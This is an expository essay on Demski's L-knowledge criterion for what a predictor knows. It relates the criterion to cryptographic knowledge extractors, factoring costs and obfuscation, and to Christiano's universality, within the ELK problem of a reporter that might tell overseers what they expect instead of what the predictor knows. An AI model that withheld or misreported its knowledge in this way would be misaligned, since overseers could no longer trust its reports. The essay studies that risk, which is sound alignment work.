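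A predictor whose trace contains a product and one of its factors counts as knowing the other factor, even if it never did the division. Long division of numbers this size takes about a million single-bit operations. More surprisingly, we can also test quickly whether a number is prime without looking for its factors, by using other properties of primes. For example, if N is prime and we raise any smaller positive number to the power N − 1 and divide by N, the remainder is always 1. Any other remainder proves that N is composite without revealing any of its factors.

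Quick tests of this kind sometimes miss a composite number, but they never label a prime as composite. An extractor can therefore answer "composite" when the test detects a composite number and abstain otherwise, which satisfies Demski's rule against errors. So a predictor can know that a number is composite without knowing its factors. To be certain that a number is prime, the extractor needs an exact test. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved in 2002 that the running time of an exact test can grow as only a fixed power of the number's length, and other exact tests are faster in practice.

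With factoring, the verdicts start to depend on an unproved assumption, that no method is much faster than the best one known. Aaronson notes that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps by the method taught in school, while the steps in the fastest known factoring method grow roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n. In September 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a challenge number of 862 bits. The work was spread over many graphics processors, but would have taken a single one about 4,900 days and would have cost about $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that a 2,048-bit number would take about ten billion times as much work. That is more than a hundred billion years on one such processor.

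Some 2,048-bit numbers are much easier to factor, such as those whose factors are close together. As a small example, 1,591 is 40<sup>2</sup> − 3<sup>2</sup>, which equals (40 − 3) × (40 + 3). An extractor can try a few differences of squares and abstain if none fits. The predictor then counts as knowing the factors of the numbers for which this works.

An encrypted message is much easier to extract if the key is also in the trace. If the key's position is known, the extractor only has to decrypt. If not, it can try every position in a trace of a billion numbers until readable text comes out, which adds about 30 to log<sub>2</sub> T. Without the key, it has 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities to try. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dependence on the observer for pseudorandom generators, programs that turn a short secret key into a long string of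 bits. The output of a strong generator contains hardly more information than the key, but an observer with limited time and no key can't distinguish it from random noise.

That verdict also assumes that such generators exist. As Aaronson explains, nobody has proved this, and their existence would imply that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. Encryption can be secure without this assumption if the key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. But every message of that length then fits the encrypted text equally well, so the trace doesn't imply the message, and even an ideal reasoner could not recover it.

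For a deterministic simulation, in which each state fixes the next, the extractor can always run the steps. If each step takes about a thousand operations, a thousand steps take about a million, but 10<sup>30</sup> steps take about 10<sup>33</sup>, so it matters whether there is a shortcut. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, and a pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If the grid is otherwise empty, we can divide 10<sup>30</sup> by four to find how many cells the glider will have moved after that many steps.

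But people have also built patterns in the Game of Life that can carry out any computation. A 1965 theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns implies that no single method can predict the outcome of every computation much faster than running it, though there may still be a shortcut for a particular one. Working out the intricate domino layout, which an ideal reasoner could do exactly, is also a simulation. How much computation this takes depends on how many dominoes there are and whether the layout has a pattern.

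Finzi and colleagues point out that observers with limited computing power can still learn a good deal about systems they cannot predict exactly. In a chaotic system, small differences grow until nobody can predict the exact state, but an observer may still learn how often the system visits each kind of state. Similarly, someone can know a region's climate without knowing next month's weather. A probable answer about the exact state does not count as L-knowledge as defined, though the frequencies themselves could count as a fact the predictor knows.

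### Many cheap steps can be expensive

L-knowledge is not closed under long chains of inference, even when each step takes little computation. Suppose the trace contains the starting state of a simulation and a number n, and we ask for the state after n steps. Suppose also that a program with K = 150 can compute this using about 2<sup>10</sup> operations per step, and that L is 200. The sum is 160 + log<sub>2</sub> n, which is below 200 when n is less than 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion. If there is no shortcut, the predictor counts as knowing the state after one trillion steps but not after two trillion, even though it could compute each state from the previous one in a single step.

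We have good reason to accept this. If knowing a fact meant knowing everything that follows from it by an easy step, the predictor would be logically omniscient again, as in Soysal's argument about trivial consequences. Accepting it also seems unlikely to hide much from people. If the reporter gives them the starting state, they can run the simulation themselves. If the predictor has already done the long calculation, the result is in its trace, and an extractor may be able to read it with little computation.

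The objection to a cut-off is that it is arbitrary. At about a trillion steps, one more step makes almost no difference to log<sub>2</sub> T, but at some point one more step changes the verdict from "knows" to "does not know". We could avoid this by giving each fact a difficulty score instead of a verdict. A fact could then score 199 or 201, and nobody would have to treat those two numbers very differently. But people also use "knows" to decide whether a reporter has left something out, which requires a threshold.

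Aaronson describes a way to have closure without omniscience. In 1965, Alan Cobham listed axioms for efficiently computable functions. Under one of them, if two functions are efficiently computable, so is the result of applying one after the other. Together, the axioms generate exactly the functions a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. An agent can therefore satisfy the axioms without being able to compute everything efficiently. Another axiom allows repeated steps but limits how many there can be, which rules out very long chains.

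Polynomial time describes how the number of steps grows as questions get longer, so it doesn't apply to a single question. Aaronson's example is chess. On boards of unlimited size, perfect play provably takes more than polynomial time. On the ordinary board, it might take about 10<sup>60</sup> steps, which counts as polynomial because it is a fixed number. Yet knowing the rules is not the same as knowing how to play perfectly. Aaronson replies that growth rates usually match what is practical, and he calls his solution a well-understood limiting case rather than a full account of knowledge. A criterion for one actual predictor and one actual trace needs a limit on the number of steps, and a long enough chain will exceed any such limit.

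L-knowledge also fails to be closed for a reason unrelated to time. Suppose that three facts are in three different entries of the trace, and that an extractor for any one of them needs 160 bits, as in the vault example. An extractor that confirms two of them together needs another 30 bits to specify the second entry, or about 190 in total, and one that confirms all three needs about 220. With L at 200, the predictor knows each fact and any two of them together, but it doesn't know that all three are true, even though reading a third entry takes hardly any time. This does little harm in practice, because we can ask about the three facts separately, but it is a reason to apply the criterion to single questions and let people combine the answers.

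### When someone finds a better algorithm

The computation needed to answer a question can also fall while the predictor stays the same. Suppose the trace contains a 2,048-bit product of two large primes, and someone publishes a short program that factors such numbers in a minute. People who had judged that the predictor didn't know the factors would now have to judge that it does.

Smaller improvements have less effect because Demski's formula uses the logarithm of running time. According to Root.cz, Lu's work on RSA-260 cut the work in the main stage of the computation about tenfold, using a known algorithm. A tenfold reduction lowers log<sub>2</sub> T by only about 3.3. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that a new attack on the simplest form of RSA, the encryption system based on factoring, would reduce the work for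 a 2,048-bit key from about 2<sup>112</sup> operations to 2<sup>90</sup>. But the attacker must first send billions of queries to a service that uses the secret key. A predictor whose trace included the answers to such queries would be closer to knowing the message than one whose trace contained only the encrypted text.

Changing the type of computer makes a much larger difference. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2.7 billion of the most resource-intensive operations for a 2,048-bit number. If we count only those, log<sub>2</sub> T is about 31, compared with more than 100 on an ordinary computer. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, estimates that the full computation would take less than a week on a machine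 with fewer than a million qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. No such machine exists yet. But someone who applies Demski's criterion has to say which kind of computer may run the extractor, because extracting the factors would be feasible only on a quantum computer.

The sorting book gives us a reason to accept that knowledge can depend on algorithms. If a mathematician breaks the cipher, the owner of the encrypted book can write SuperSort the next day, although neither the owner's memory nor the book has changed. It seems natural to say the owner now has the knowledge at their disposal. Aaronson shows that mathematicians already talk about primes this way. In 2011, the largest known prime was 2<sup>43,112,609</sup> − 1. "The first prime larger than that" also picks out exactly one number, and a program is guaranteed to find it eventually, but nobody would have called it a known prime.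 Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast algorithm for writing out the digits of the first number but no provably fast algorithm for the second. By his standard, a proof of a conjecture about the gaps between primes would make the second number known too.

On the other hand, what a predictor knows ought to depend on the predictor. If someone discovered this year how to find the factors, it would be strange to conclude that a reporter withheld them last year.

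Part of the disagreement is about whether people must know how to write the program or whether it only has to exist. Demski defines L-knowledge by whether a suitable program exists, even if nobody has found it. If a short, fast factoring program exists, the predictor has L-knowledge of the factors before anyone discovers the program, and the discovery changes only what people are entitled to say. Counting only programs that people know how to write fits the idea of feasible use better. The predictor's knowledge itself can then change over time and depend on who is asking.

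A real example of the difference arose in November 2026, when some people believed a rumour that OpenAI or Anthropic had found an efficient factoring algorithm and not published it. ASCII.jp's *AIが暗号技術を揺るがす発見* reported that Aaronson was nearly certain that AI companies had some major cryptographic result but much less sure that it concerned factoring. *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎* (路老闆, 2026) concluded from the public statements that no government, company or research team had announced a break of 2,048-bit RSA by 5 December. Suppose the rumour was true and the algorithm was practical. If a program only has to exist, every predictor with such a product in its trace already knew the factors. If the program also has to be available, those predictors knew the factors from the company's point of view but not from anyone else's.

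Even a genuine polynomial-time algorithm might not change the verdict. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA* considers an algorithm that takes n<sup>10</sup> operations for a number of n bits. For 2,048 bits, that is 2<sup>110</sup> operations, about the same as existing methods. New proofs can also leave the amount of computation unchanged. In November 2026, Google published a proof by its Cogentic system that would improve the guaranteed speed of factoring. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) describes the proof as still in need of checking. The guaranteed running time would grow with the size of the number at roughly the rate that the best existing method's already appears to. The proof would make people more certain about running times without making any 2,048-bit number easier to factor.

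If we define knowledge by whether an extractor exists, then once we fix L and the kind of computer, whether the predictor knows a fact depends only on the predictor and its trace. But claims of ignorance stay provisional. Someone who says the predictor knows a fact can produce the extractor, while someone who says it doesn't can only point out that nobody has found a fast method so far. When we judge whether a reporter left out something it should have included, it seems fairer to count only the methods available when it answered. A program that nobody could have found doesn't help the people asking the questions, and Demski himself warns that the right translation of a predictor's trace may be easy to run but intractable to find.

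## The same idea in cryptography: knowledge extractors

Cryptographers needed a definition like Demski's decades before he proposed his, because many of their protocols depend on one machine showing another that it knows a secret. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff suggested the idea of a proof of knowledge in 1985. In *On Defining Proofs Of Knowledge* (1992), Bellare and Goldreich complained that the commonly cited definitions were inadequate for some of their uses and kept misleading new researchers, and they proposed the definition that became standard. Under their definition, a machine knows a secret if someone could modify the machine to output the secret. They model the modification as an efficient algorithm that uses the original machine as an oracle, sending it inputs and reading its replies without looking inside.

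### What the definition has to rule out

A proof of knowledge has to show that the prover knows a secret, not just that the secret exists. Lindell, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Knowledge*, gives the example of someone who claims to know the shortest path from A to B. A shortest path certainly exists, but this person may not have found it. Similarly, in the public-key system Lindell describes, every possible public key has a matching secret key, so proving that the secret key exists doesn't show who has it.

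The prover is the machine that claims to know the secret, and the verifier is the machine that sends it questions and then accepts or rejects. The secret is called a witness. It is a solution to some public problem, and anyone who has it can quickly check that it is correct.

It is harder to define what it means for the prover to know the witness. In *On Σ-protocols*, Damgård (2010) asks whether the witness must appear in the machine's memory at some point, or whether it is enough for the program to encode it somehow, and how we could tell that it was there. The same questions arise about a predictor's execution trace. Under the standard definition, which avoids these questions, a machine knows something if we can use the machine to compute it efficiently. Damgård remarks that if we can pull the information out, "it must somehow have been in there".

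In Lindell's final definition, a machine knows the witness if a second machine, called a knowledge extractor, can output the witness whenever the first machine, the prover, can convince the verifier. The extractor must get the witness by interacting with the prover, and we must fix one extractor in advance for all provers and all public keys. Otherwise, we could choose a program that just prints the secret key for a given public key, and every machine would count as knowing every secret. The definition also makes what the extractor must do depend on what the prover can do, because the extractor might otherwise find the witness without the prover's help.

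### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

Damgård's main example is a protocol by Schnorr, which we can follow with numbers small enough to check by hand. All the public numbers are remainders after division by 23. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. Because they repeat every eleven steps, only the exponent's remainder after division by 11 matters.

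The prover's secret is 7, and its public value is 13, the seventh number in the list. Anyone can find the secret by counting along the list when the numbers are this small, but no known method finds it in a realistic time on an ordinary computer when they are hundreds of digits long.

The prover chooses a random number, called a nonce, which is 5 in this run. It sends the verifier a commitment, 2<sup>5</sup>, which is 9. The verifier replies with a random challenge between 0 and 10. The prover multiplies the challenge by its secret, adds the nonce, and sends back the remainder after division by 11. For a challenge of 3, the sum is 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, so the response is 4.

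The verifier can check the response without knowing 5 or 7. It raises 2 to the power of the response and checks that the result equals the commitment times the public value raised to the power of the challenge. An honest response always passes, because 2<sup>5 + 7e</sup> equals 2<sup>5</sup> × (2<sup>7</sup>)<sup>e</sup> for any challenge e. The table shows two challenges for the same commitment.

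| | Challenge 3 | Challenge 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 9 | 9 |
| Response | 4 | 6 |
| 2 to the power of the response | 16 | 18 |
| 9 × 13 to the power of the challenge | 16 | 18 |

Someone who has both responses can work out the secret. Both contain the same nonce, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The responses differ by 2 and the challenges differ by 5, so 5 times the secret must leave remainder 2 after division by 11. To divide by 5 in this arithmetic, we multiply by 9, because 5 × 9 = 45 leaves remainder 1. This gives 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves remainder 7, so the secret is 7. We can check this by raising 2 to the power 7 and getting 13.

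This calculation doesn't depend on how the prover found its responses. If a machine can answer two different challenges correctly after sending the same commitment, we can compute the secret, even if the number 7 never appeared in its memory.

A single correct response shows much less. Someone without the secret could guess that the challenge will be 3, pick 4 as the response, and work backwards to 9, the commitment that makes the check come out right. If the guess was correct, the conversation would look exactly like the honest one. If the challenge turned out to be 8, though, they couldn't work out the right response. So we can't tell from a record of the conversation whether the prover knows the secret. That depends on what the prover would have answered if the challenge had been different.

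### Rewinding as a modification

A real verifier gets only one response for each commitment. An extractor gets two by rewinding the prover. After the prover sends its commitment, the extractor saves the prover's complete state, sends the challenge 3 and reads the response. It then restores the saved state and sends the challenge 8.

We can view the extractor as a modified prover. A short program wraps the prover's unchanged code, copies the prover's state, runs the last step twice, and does a subtraction and a division. The new machine takes roughly twice as long to run and outputs the secret, which the original never did. In Demski's terms it is a close variant of the prover, though his L-knowledge allows a separate extractor for each predictor, while Bellare and Goldreich require a single extractor that works on any prover.

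The method works only because restoring the state also restores the nonce. If the prover had chosen a new nonce of 1 before the second challenge, its response to 8 would have been 2, and the same calculation would have given a secret of 4. The extractor could detect the error, because 2<sup>4</sup> is 16 and the public value is 13.

Nobody can rewind a person, or a machine on the other side of a network. The definition requires only that someone with the prover's program could rewind it, so a prover can know a secret by this standard and still keep it from every verifier. A reporter has an advantage over a verifier because the people who run the predictor can copy and restart it as often as they like.

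### Knowledge error and running time

In the small example, a prover without the secret passes with probability 1/11 by guessing the challenge. Cryptographers call this probability the knowledge error, κ. In Damgård's version, the challenge has t bits and the knowledge error is 2<sup>−t</sup>, so with 80 bits a guess would succeed about once in 10<sup>24</sup> attempts.

Let ε be the probability that a particular prover convinces the verifier. If ε is no greater than κ, the definition asks nothing of the extractor, because the prover may only be guessing. If ε is greater, the extractor must output a correct witness in an expected time of at most

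|x|<sup>c</sup> / (ε − κ),

where |x| is the length of the public statement, c is a constant, and each use of the prover counts as one step. The limit rises without bound as ε falls towards κ.

Damgård's proof shows why, using a table with a row for each set of random choices the prover might make and a column for each challenge. We mark a cell if the prover would pass with those choices and that challenge. ε is the fraction of marked cells, and the extractor needs to find two marked cells in the same row.

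If the prover always passes, every cell has a mark, so two queries are enough. Now suppose that the prover has 1,000 possible sets of random choices, and that it can answer only one challenge in each of 999 rows and two in the last row. There are 1,001 marks in 11,000 cells, so ε exceeds κ by just 1/11,000. An extractor that picks rows at random and tries all eleven challenges in each will need 1,000 rows on average, or 11,000 queries, to find the row with two marks. If we removed the extra mark, ε would equal κ, and the extractor could search forever without finding such a row.

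Both provers count as knowing the secret, but extracting it from the second takes thousands of times more work. The time limit works like a difficulty score for each fact, except that it depends on how well the prover performs, which gives an independent reason to allow more time in some cases than in others.

The longer running time is usually not a problem in the proofs where cryptographers use extractors. Lindell explains that the extractor needs to run only when the verifier accepts. If a prover succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the knowledge error is zero, extraction may take a thousand times longer, but it is needed only a thousandth as often, so the average running time stays the same.

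In *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, Goldreich is uneasy about measuring efficiency by an average. Suppose a machine runs for 2<sup>20</sup> steps (about a million) in one case out of 2<sup>20</sup>, and quickly otherwise. The rare cases add only one step to its average. If it ran for 2<sup>400</sup> steps in those cases instead, they would add 2<sup>380</sup>. Goldreich doesn't see why the two machines should count as fundamentally different, since both are fast in all but the same tiny fraction of cases. He therefore proposes a stricter definition, in which the extractor must always finish in polynomial time and must almost always succeed if the prover's chance of convincing the verifier is more than negligible.

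He shows that some protocols satisfy it. In one, the prover claims to know a route around a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The prover relabels the points at random and commits to the relabelled network, as if sealing each connection in an envelope. The verifier then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the prover opens every envelope and reveals the relabelling, which shows that the right network was sealed. If it lands tails, the prover opens only the envelopes for the connections on the route. Anyone who had both answers to the same commitment could work out the route in the original network, but one answer alone doesn't reveal it.

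The prover and verifier repeat this n times. In each round, Goldreich's extractor gets the prover's answers to both results of the coin toss. If both are correct, it has the route. If neither is, the real verifier would have rejected, and the extractor can stop. If only one is correct, it continues from that answer to the next round. It therefore needs at most 2n answers, and it fails only if the prover's chance of passing is 2<sup>−n</sup> or less, which is about one in a million for twenty rounds.

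Goldreich conjectured that some ordinary proofs of knowledge do not meet the stricter standard. Later work by Barak, Lindell and Vadhan supports the conjecture, assuming certain strong one-way functions exist. So even in cryptography, whether a machine counts as knowing something can depend on how we measure the extractor's time.

### Knowledge without a conversation

Schnorr's extractor needs a challenge that it can change. When a machine only produces an output, there is no challenge to change, so cryptographers use extractable functions when they want to conclude that the machine knows an input that the function maps to that output.

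A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. It is extractable if any machine that produces a valid output must also know an input that gives it. Boyle and Pass, in *Limits of Extractability Assumptions with Distributional Auxiliary Input*, define this for a function picked at random from a family. For every efficient machine that receives the chosen function and outputs a value in its range, there must be an efficient companion that sees everything the machine saw and outputs a matching input, failing with only negligible probability.

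One example they mention is the knowledge-of-exponent assumption. Suppose someone picks a secret number a and publishes 2 and 2<sup>a</sup>, calculated as in Schnorr's protocol. If a is 3, the published numbers are 2 and 8. The function takes an input x to the pair 2<sup>x</sup> and 8<sup>x</sup>, so the input 7 gives 13 and 12. In every valid pair, the second number is the cube of the first. Only 11 of the 121 possible pairs of powers are valid, and with realistic numbers, valid pairs are far too rare to find by luck. Someone who knew that a was 3 could cube any number on the list without knowing its exponent. For everyone else, the only known method is to choose x and raise both published numbers to the power x. The assumption is that no other efficient method exists, so whoever outputs a valid pair has a way to get x.

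Here each machine may have a different companion, and the assumption requires only that the companion exist, even if nobody knows how to find it. Demski's definition of L-knowledge also requires only existence. Canetti and Dakdouk's *Towards a Theory of Extractable Functions* describes the companion as recovering the input from the machine's internal state. This makes it more like a reporter than Schnorr's extractor is, since that extractor reads only the prover's replies.

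### When no extractor can exist

Bitansky, Canetti, Paneth and Rosen showed that this kind of extraction is not always possible if certain methods of hiding programs exist. Their result concerns auxiliary input, extra information that both the machine and its companion receive. As Boyle and Pass state it, if indistinguishability obfuscators exist for all polynomial-size circuits, then no one-way function is extractable with arbitrary auxiliary input.

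An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still does the same thing but is hard to understand. An indistinguishability obfuscator guarantees only that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient method can tell their rewritten versions apart. A polynomial-size circuit is a program that takes inputs of a fixed length and whose size is at most some fixed power of that length.

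The proof uses a program with a secret seed. Given the description of a function from the family, the program combines it with the seed to produce a random-looking input x, and outputs the function's value at x. The auxiliary input is an obfuscated copy of this program. A machine can produce a valid output just by running the copy, and its companion must find a matching input.

If the obfuscation hid everything about the seed, the companion could do no better than someone trying to invert the function at a random point. This intuition was old, but Barak and others had proved that for many programs no obfuscator can hide that much. Bitansky and colleagues avoided this problem by making two substitutions.

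The proof first replaces the program with one that has the right output for the chosen function written into it, and that contains an altered seed from which nobody can work out the original x. Both programs give the same outputs, so nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. Next, the proof replaces the written-in output with the function's value at a truly random point. Nobody can efficiently detect this change either, even with the altered seed. So if the companion succeeded with the original program, it must still succeed after both changes, because otherwise its failure would give an efficient way to tell the programs apart. But it would then be reversing the function at a random point, which is impossible if the function is one-way.

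When Boyle and Pass wrote, there was only a candidate for such an obfuscator. Jain, Lin and Sahai later constructed one for all polynomial-size circuits in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), starting from four assumptions. One is about groups of the general kind used in Schnorr's protocol, two are about recovering secrets from equations with errors, and one is about very simple pseudorandom generators. Each assumes that a problem is hard even for attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but the premise of the impossibility result is now much better supported.

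Extraction may still be possible in ordinary circumstances despite this result. The auxiliary input that prevents it is a program designed for one particular family of functions, and Boyle and Pass still find it plausible that extractable functions exist when the auxiliary input is just random bits. Their own theorem concerns a single distribution of auxiliary input that would prevent extraction for every family with a given output length. Assuming that a standard kind of hash function exists, they prove that either no such family is extractable with that auxiliary input, or a stronger form of obfuscation is impossible. This stronger form is also an assumption about knowledge, since it requires that anyone who can tell two obfuscated programs apart must know an input on which the programs differ.

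The result of Bitansky and colleagues means that a predictor's complete execution trace may not be enough to extract a fact its forecast depends on. Suppose a screen in the vault displays the output of such an obfuscated program, and the predictor forecasts the screen by running a copy of the program. The forecast depends on x, and the trace records every step of the calculation, but if the obfuscator is secure, no efficient extractor can find x or any other input that gives the same output. Demski's criterion then implies that the predictor doesn't know x, for much the same reason that the owner of an encrypted book doesn't know how to write SuperSort. The example shows that a correct forecast doesn't guarantee access to everything it was computed from, though the example is artificial and there is no reason to expect trained networks to obfuscate themselves this way.

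### A machine that skips the secret

Another result shows how an argument about what a machine must know can go wrong. In the learning-with-errors problem, we are given a list of linear equations whose right-hand sides are all slightly off, and we must find the secret numbers that almost solve them. Only a tiny fraction of possible lists have such a solution. The only way to produce such a list seems to be to pick the secret first, calculate the right-hand sides, and add the errors. The security analyses of several designs for short cryptographic proofs relied on an assumption of this kind.

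Debris-Alazard, Fallahpour and Stehlé (2024), in *Quantum Oblivious LWE Sampling and Insecurity of Standard Model Lattice-Based SNARKs*, found a quantum algorithm that produces such lists efficiently without knowing the secret. It prepares a quantum state that combines the lists for all possible secrets and errors, with no separate record of which secret goes with which list, and then measures it to get one valid list. If the learning-with-errors problem is hard, no efficient extractor can get the secret by inspecting the algorithm. This invalidates the assumption behind those security analyses, although Debris-Alazard and colleagues stress that it doesn't break the designs themselves.

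Debris-Alazard and colleagues also had to decide what an extractor may observe. An extractor for an ordinary program can be given the program, its input and all its random choices, which together determine everything the program did. But a quantum measurement adds randomness that was not recorded beforehand, and observing a quantum state can change it. They therefore let the extractor observe the whole process, provided that the algorithm's state stays nearly the same as it would have been unobserved.

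The argument that the SmartVault's predictor must represent the photograph has a similar form to the one that failed. The counterexample does not count directly against the SmartVault argument, because it needs a quantum computer and the problem still appears hard for ordinary ones. But it is a reason to want a proof or a working extractor before concluding that a machine must represent a fact because we can think of no other way for it to do its job.

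### What the vault lacks

The cryptographer's extractor can check its answers. If it gets 7, it raises 2 to the power 7, gets 13, and stops. If it gets 4 from a faulty run, it can discard the answer and try again. Lindell uses this to show that an extractor that succeeds only occasionally is as good as a slower one that always succeeds, because we can run the first until it produces a witness that passes the check. Some questions about a predictor also have answers we can check. If an extractor outputs factors of a number in the trace, we can multiply them to see whether they are correct.

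In the situations ELK is about, we can't check a report that the diamond is gone, so the direct translator and the human simulator look equally good. Running either one again or training more reporters doesn't help unless we have some other way to choose between them.

The vault also has nothing like Schnorr's algebra, which guarantees that the secret can be extracted from any prover good enough to pass. We can rewind a predictor by saving its state after it has processed the video so far, then asking for forecasts under several sequences of actions, including one in which a robot arm reaches for the diamond. If the forecast shows the arm knocking over a photograph, we learn that the diamond on camera is fake. But a more careful thief might use a screen that also shows a convincing picture of an arm picking up a diamond. Two correct responses in Schnorr's protocol determine the secret whatever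 the prover is like, but any number of correct forecasts may be compatible with both a diamond in the room and a good enough fake.

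## Separating the predictor's knowledge from the extractor's own work

L-knowledge lets us choose a different extractor for every fact and every night, whereas the standard definition of a proof of knowledge requires us to fix one in advance. Any program that is short and fast enough can establish that the predictor knows a fact. The predictor could therefore get credit for an answer that the program already contains or works out for itself.

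### Programs that bring their own answer

The simplest such program always gives the same answer. Demski's rule against errors doesn't exclude it when the correct answer never changes. If the vault stands north of the equator in every situation we consider, a program of about ten bits that always answers "north" is never wrong. A predictor that has only seen the inside of the vault then has L-knowledge of the hemisphere. We could prevent this by requiring the correct answer to be "yes" on some of the nights when the program answers and "no" on others.

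Constant answers become a bigger problem if we allow some errors. Suppose the diamond is missing on one night in a thousand. A program that always answers "in the room" is right 99.9 per cent of the time, so it meets a 95 per cent standard.

Other programs calculate the answer without the predictor's help. Suppose a screen in the vault shows a 2,048-bit number, and we ask whether the number is prime. The execution trace includes the camera's input, so an extractor can read the digits there and test them. The predictor may have only copied the digits into its forecast. The extractor could work equally well from a photograph of the screen, so if its success counted as the predictor's knowledge, we would have to say that the photograph also knows whether the number is prime. For a fixed theorem of arithmetic, such as the primality of 6,299, the extractor doesn't need the trace.

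The same thing could happen with the diamond. A long enough extractor could contain its own model of thieves and cameras and infer the theft from the video without using anything the predictor computed.

### What a stored answer costs

Lookup programs, which recognise one particular night and give a stored answer for it, limit how large L can usefully be. Demski noted that this limit depends on how long and slow a program must be to recognise the situation in question.

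A rough calculation, which is not Demski's, gives an idea of the value. Suppose the predictor could face 2<sup>60</sup> situations, or about a billion billion. A program can reduce each trace to a fingerprint, a short string of bits calculated so that different traces get unrelated strings. If the fingerprint has 80 bits, the chance that at least one other situation shares the fingerprint of the one we want is about 2<sup>60</sup>/2<sup>80</sup>, or one in a million. The program stores that fingerprint and the right answer, calculates the fingerprint of whatever trace it receives, and answers only if the two match.

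Suppose the rest of the program, including the stored answer, takes 300 bits, and the program reads the trace in 2<sup>40</sup> steps. Then K is 380, log<sub>2</sub> T is 40, and the sum is 420. If L is above 420, a program of this kind exists for practically every situation and every yes-or-no question. The predictor then counts as knowing whether the guard had eggs for breakfast as long as its traces differ from one another, even if they contain no evidence about breakfast.

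If each trace contains a serial number, a cleverer program can store 60 bits and read a single entry, which lowers the sum to perhaps 370. But it could not store much less than 60 bits for a typical situation, because each of the 2<sup>60</sup> situations requires a different program to pick it out.

In the earlier vault example, the extractor that read a single entry came to about 160, so we could exclude lookup programs by setting L at 200. A real extractor may need a higher L than a lookup program does. Suppose evidence about the diamond is spread over 4,096 numbers in the trace, and the extractor has to multiply each by its own 16-bit weight. The weights alone take 65,536 bits, so any L high enough to allow this extractor is more than 150 times as high as a lookup program needs.

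A reader who commented on Demski's proposal doubted that a suitable L exists for programs of realistic size, and the calculation supports that doubt. The reader also thought that only a limited number of latent variables can be L-known for any given L. This would be true if programs had to answer in every situation, because there are fewer than 2<sup>L</sup> programs shorter than L bits, and each could be right about only one yes-or-no variable. But a program that abstains on all nights except one is never wrong about a variable that has the stored value on that night, and half of all possible variables do. Two lookup programs, one storing "yes" and the other "no" for the same night, therefore cover every possible variable.

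### Christiano's condition about hard work

Three years before Demski, Christiano faced a similar problem in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He wanted to define when a question-answering system is better informed than some other computation, so he needed ways to ascribe beliefs to computations that don't answer questions. We might watch a program choose chess moves, assume that it is trying to win, and infer that it expects a certain line of play to favour Black. Or we might ask how a program's output depends on the facts. If it outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, we could conclude that it knows the number is prime. Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this second method precise, because it requires supposing that a prime number is composite.

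He wants to count only beliefs that some "reasonable" procedure would ascribe. He says that, intuitively, the procedure itself must not do the "hard work". He calls this the most informal part of his definition and relies on examples to explain it.

Christiano could leave this informal because of how he planned to use the definition. His question-answering system has to do better than every set of beliefs that a reasonable procedure ascribes to the other computation. If he allows a few strange procedures, the system has more sets of beliefs to beat, but the strange ones are mostly easy to beat. One commenter asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano replied that we may ascribe any fixed beliefs we like to it, even beliefs about which operations will please God. In his view, a computation is hard to compete with only when it does real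 work that makes its beliefs accurate.

Demski can't be so relaxed, because a lookup program's answer is accurate even though the predictor did no work to make it so. Christiano remarks that two computations might produce the same result, one by doing a lot of work and the other because someone wrote the result into it, and that we might reasonably trust only the first. This remark applies to lookup programs. For any given night, one lookup program stores "gone" and another stores "in the room", and only someone who already knows where the diamond is can tell which to trust.

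When a computation contains all the details but none of our concepts, it is hard to tell what counts as hard work. Christiano imagines a program that simulates a room atom by atom, with a person called Alice inside it. Before we can ascribe any beliefs about Alice to the program, we have to find her among the atoms. Christiano acknowledges that his notion of a reasonable procedure becomes fuzzy here, and assumes that some reasonable procedure can find her. If the SmartVault's predictor simulated atoms, an extractor would have to find the diamond by recognising a large crystal of carbon, which seems more like translation than hard work. An extractor that had to run the simulation for another hour to find out where the crystal ends up would be doing work that the predictor had not done. Many cases fall between these two, and Christiano's condition doesn't specify which of them count as hard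 work.

### Playing chess with a waterfall

Aaronson discusses an argument, made in different versions by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, in which the person interpreting a physical system does all the computing. A waterfall might have a million possible starting states, each leading to a different final state. We could assign a different chess position to each starting state and label the resulting final state with the best move in that position. Under this labelling, the waterfall plays perfect chess in a million positions. We could make it factor numbers instead just by changing the labels. Defenders of the argument conclude that what a physical system computes depends entirely on the observer.

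Aaronson argues that to choose a chess move with a waterfall, we would need an efficient program that turns a chess position into a starting state and then reads a good move from the final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such program would solve the chess problem itself. More precisely, he conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs about as much time and memory. The labels in the example are a table of a million best moves, so anyone who has them doesn't need the waterfall.

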